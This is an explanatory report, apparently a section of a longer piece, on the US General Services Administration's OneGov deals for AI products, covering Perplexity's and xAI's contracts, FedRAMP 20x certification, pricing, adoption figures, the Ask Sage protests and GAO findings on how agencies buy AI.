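By late 2026, agencies could invite more AI makers to bid against each other. GSA signed with xAI in September 2025 and Perplexity that November, then added smaller firms in 2026. In GSA's announcement of one of the later deals, Laura Stanton said it "expands the range of AI-enabled capabilities available to agencies".

### Perplexity's direct contract

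On 19 November 2025, GSA announced that agencies could buy Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government for $0.25 per agency for 18 months. The product can search the web and, if an agency connects them, its SharePoint, OneDrive or Outlook accounts. Perplexity already offered federal staff a free version that needs no contract. According to FedScoop's *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (2025), Perplexity automatically recognises most federal networks and gives staff on them stronger security.

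An 18-month term starting at the announcement would end on 19 May 2027, but GSA lists the end date as 31 March 2027 without explaining the difference. The March date would fit a term that started on 1 October 2025, before the announcement. It is also unclear whether 31 March is the last day to order or the last day of service, so an agency joining late should check the end date in its own order.

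Perplexity was the first AI company to sell a OneGov product through its own Schedule contract. Agencies order on GSA Advantage!, GSA's online store, without a reseller or other third party, as Washington Technology's *GSA, Perplexity ink first direct-to-government OneGov deal* (2025) explains. Avoiding a reseller's margin saves almost nothing on a 25-cent order, but it could save more when Perplexity charges a commercial price. The agency also has one company to hold responsible if the product falls short.

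Buying directly from the vendor makes less difference to daily support. In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, Felipe Millon, OpenAI's head of government sales, said OpenAI itself trains and supports staff at the Department of Health and Human Services, even though that order went through the reseller Carahsoft. GSA's Lawrence Hale said getting a major maker onto the Schedule takes time. A year after the Perplexity deal, GSA still sent buyers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to a reseller.

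### FedRAMP 20x and AI prioritisation

GSA's announcement also described Perplexity as one of only two services with FedRAMP's "AI Prioritization". At that point, FedRAMP had only agreed to review the product sooner and had not given it security approval, although FedScoop reported that Perplexity had received "prioritized authorization".

The review uses FedRAMP 20x, a faster route to authorisation that was still a pilot in 2025. Companies traditionally described their security in long written documents. Under 20x they supply evidence for a set of Key Security Indicators, and software checks much of it automatically. GSA (2025) said this would cut the process from months to a few weeks.

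In August 2025 a council of agencies' chief information officers asked FedRAMP to prioritise AI assistants. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions. A service must have features that large organisations need, such as single sign-on and role-based access controls. It must keep customer data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data may leave the customer's environment without permission. At least five of the 24 large agencies must want the service, or the council must recommend it. The service must be available on the Schedule, and the company must be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

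Companies that qualify get extra help with their submission and can submit outside the normal window, but they still have to pass the review. FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise on its priority list in September 2025, when OpenAI planned to complete the Low-level review by early November. The authorisation came in early 2026, according to FedScoop. A 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 may explain part of the delay. GSA also warned that the focus on AI would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects.

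Perplexity received its authorisation on 1 February 2026, also at the Low level, according to FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*. In May, FedRAMP (2026) renamed authorisations "certifications" and replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels with Classes B, C and D. Perplexity reached Class C on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

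In *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, Will (2026) reports that Perplexity was the first company to reach Class C under the full 20x rules. ChatGPT held a Class C certification from the pilot, and Gemini for Government held a Class B certification. Anthropic had begun the 20x process, although Claude for Government already had High authorisation by another route.

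Perplexity had no FedRAMP authorisation for more than ten weeks after GSA announced the deal. For almost nine months after that, it had only the Low level, which suits data whose loss would do limited harm. Once it reached Moderate, agencies that needed that level had about five months left at the 25-cent price.

### xAI and the smaller deals

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to provide its Grok models for $0.42 per organisation until March 2027. GSA announced the deal on 25 September 2025, calling its 18-month term the longest of any OneGov AI agreement at the time. One payment covers every employee of the department, agency or bureau that orders. xAI also promised training and engineers to help agencies put Grok to use.

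The agreement includes an "upgrade path" to Grok subscriptions that align with FedRAMP and Defense Department security levels and allow heavier use, which implies that the 42-cent version doesn't meet those levels and has lower usage limits. GSA did not announce a price for the upgrade, so an agency with sensitive data could not tell from the announcement what Grok would cost. GSA's August 2026 list still named Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, so either the list was out of date or agencies were getting a model more than a year old.

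Amazon's credits of up to $1 billion are more for cloud computing than for AI assistants. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance programmes, was the first agency to use them. Its chief information officer, Patrick Newbold, called the decision a "no-brainer" because one negotiation could replace 50.

The two newest deals cover more specialised software. CORAS sells a platform called GARY, which directs AI agents to produce reports, analysis and other paperwork for a person to approve. Until 30 September 2027, agencies get 80% off the reporting product and 40% off the one that carries out whole workflows. They can also pilot the platform for 90 days. In October 2026, (US)AI became the first small business with a direct OneGov contract. Konkel reports that the company will discount licences and pilots of its Intelligent Computing Platform until 30 September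 2028.

### The AI offers in November 2026

The table below uses the prices GSA listed on 25 November 2026 under its new label, "SI". GSA left Meta and Microsoft out of its version, so the last two rows add them.

| Product | Price | Until | Eligible buyers | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal | Reseller |
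| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal | Reseller |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal | Reseller |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal | GSA Advantage! |
| xAI's Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal | Reseller |
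| GSA's USAi | Platform fee plus usage | No date listed | Federal | GSA |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Free first year with G5, then discounts | Varies; opt-in closed in September 2026 | Federal | Reseller |
| Meta's Llama | Free, but hosting costs extra | No end date | Anyone who accepts Meta's licence | Download or cloud provider |

The three remaining nominal prices end between late February and 31 March 2027. Unless the companies extend them, agencies could have to negotiate three new prices within about five weeks.

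### Sellers, products and models

In August 2025 OneGov covered three makers of AI assistants and models: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Perplexity brought the total to seven, and CORAS and (US)AI have since added more specialised products. The sales channel is less varied, because Carahsoft handled the original offers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

Agencies can also choose from more kinds of product. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are general assistants that do much the same work. Copilot works inside office software, Llama can run on an agency's own servers, and CORAS automates reporting. Perplexity is harder to categorize, because its main feature is answering questions with cited web sources, which the general assistants can do too.

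The number of independent model makers has grown less than the number of vendors. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models. Perplexity lets users choose among several models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It also has its own model, Sonar, but built the early 2025 version on Meta's Llama. That leaves xAI and Meta as the clearly new sources, bringing the total from three to five. Since anyone could already download Llama, xAI's Grok is the only new family of models that a later OneGov deal made cheaper.

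Independent models matter because nobody knows which company will lead in a few years. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista just before another Google overtakes it. If two products depend on the same model, buying both gives an agency little protection against that model falling behind.

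Perplexity sells access to other companies' models, and its users can change models without a new order, so an agency is less tied to any one model maker. Until March 2027, an agency can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Perplexity for 25 cents, while both makers now charge by the token. GSA's announcement gives no usage limits, so an agency would need to check those first. The agency would also depend on Perplexity's suppliers, who could raise their prices or withdraw a model.

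### Access, orders and use

Agencies had placed more than 120 AI orders by May 2026, giving about 3.4 million people access to the products, GSA's Birgit Smeltzer said in Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says*. That averages about 28,000 people per order.

The 3.4 million figure counts people who have access, whether or not they use the product. If an agency switches on ChatGPT for its whole workforce, GSA can count employees who never open it. The total also looks high, because the government employs only a little over two million civilians outside the Postal Service. It must include military personnel or contractors, or count some people more than once when their agency has several products.

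GSA officials chose to pay for USAi according to use because they did not expect most employees to use it much. Several thousand people had used it by May 2026. USAi is a separate platform from ChatGPT and Gemini, so this figure is little evidence of how many people use those tools, but it shows that far fewer people may use a tool than have access to it.

GSA has not published orders or users by vendor. Smeltzer named the departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State among the buyers but did not say what each had bought. Health and Human Services was the first to take OpenAI's $1 offer.

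There is only indirect evidence of how widely agencies use Perplexity. FedRAMP listed one agency authorisation for its product in May 2026 and three by the end of October. This suggests agencies were slow to adopt the 25-cent product, though some may have ordered it before completing their security approval. Orders also don't include use of the free version. A Perplexity spokesperson said its use rose at every agency during the 2025 shutdown, but gave no numbers. FedRAMP has said it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use products certified in the 20x pilot.

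It is therefore impossible to tell whether the newer vendors won a substantial share of orders or agencies bought mostly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, which sells AI services to government, protested the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements on 15 August 2025, within days of these early deals. It filed the protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and also decides contract disputes. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the complaints.

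Ask Sage argued that GSA had avoided competition and broken the rules for pricing commercial products. It said the products lacked FedRAMP authorisation and could not handle some sensitive data, which would shut out the Defense Department and many other agencies. It also objected to GSA's use of Carahsoft, because OneGov was supposed to deal directly with makers. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force chief software officer, said agencies did not know what they would pay after the first year. He said the one-dollar price covered only the user interface and agencies would pay regular fees for secure versions of the models.

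GAO was due to decide by 24 November 2025, but no decision appears to be public. GAO often closes protests without publishing a decision, for instance when the company withdraws, so the lack of one does not show who won. The OpenAI and Anthropic offers continued into autumn 2026.

GSA did not respond to Washington Technology's request for comment. Its general guidance requires agencies to follow the normal competition rules when they order, but Ask Sage was also challenging how GSA had made the agreements. GSA says it sets up OneGov agreements through "competitive, FAR-based processes", without describing the competition behind any particular AI deal.

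Ask Sage was right that OpenAI had no FedRAMP authorisation and that later prices were unknown. GSA has since addressed the first problem for ChatGPT through FedRAMP 20x, and the second by publishing discounts that last more than two years. It still sells both companies' products through resellers. Ask Sage had a commercial interest in the outcome, but a small firm that has to charge for its software cannot easily compete with a product that costs a dollar. Nominal prices may therefore have discouraged some smaller sellers that would have widened the choice of vendors.

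### GSA between the agency and the vendor

Some officials worried more about GSA's role as an intermediary than about which vendors were selling. Mike Horton, acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation until November 2025, told FedScoop that a contract needs a statement of work written for the agency's own tasks, which a general government-wide agreement cannot provide. He also said that accountability becomes unclear if GSA's contracting officers stand between an agency and its vendor. Another federal AI leader, unnamed by FedScoop, complained of having to leave voicemails for GSA staff who had no incentive to help.

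Hale replied that GSA negotiates prices and terms but does not act as a middleman for daily support. Millon agreed, saying agencies go directly to OpenAI. A person involved in the vendors' talks with GSA said that agencies with a problem "call us; they don't call GSA". A reseller's executive thought the publicity had made OneGov purchases look complicated, when agencies simply order them like anything else on the Schedule.

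These replies address technical support better than they address Horton's concern about enforcing a contract. Under the Schedule's long-standing rules, an agency's contracting officer can settle disputes about how a company performs an order, but must refer disputes about the Schedule contract's terms to GSA. An agency can therefore press a vendor over poor service on its own order, but has less control if the problem lies in a term GSA negotiated.

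### When the vendor starts the purchase

A OneGov offer also changes how a purchase begins, because an agency may see a cheap product before deciding what it needs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) compares purchases that agencies initiate with ones that vendors initiate. It examines 13 AI projects at four agencies, and 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. All of these predate OneGov, so the findings apply to OneGov's AI deals only by analogy.

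In one case, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot GSA had not asked for. GAO found that such purchases can bring new tools into use faster. But an agency may end up without contract terms written for AI, and then face unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable over time.

Starting with the agency's own needs allows more careful planning, but it is slow. Officials at Veterans Affairs said some contracts take two years to award. Existing contracts are quicker to use but can limit what an agency can require of the vendor, a trade-off that also applies to OneGov. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used one to get AI help with disaster planning in time for its deadlines, but could not require the vendor to keep testing the tool after the award.

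GAO did not recommend one approach over another because it said it was too soon to know which works best. It found that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA were not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI, and all four agreed to start. Until they do, an agency considering Perplexity or Grok may have no record of another agency's experience to consult.
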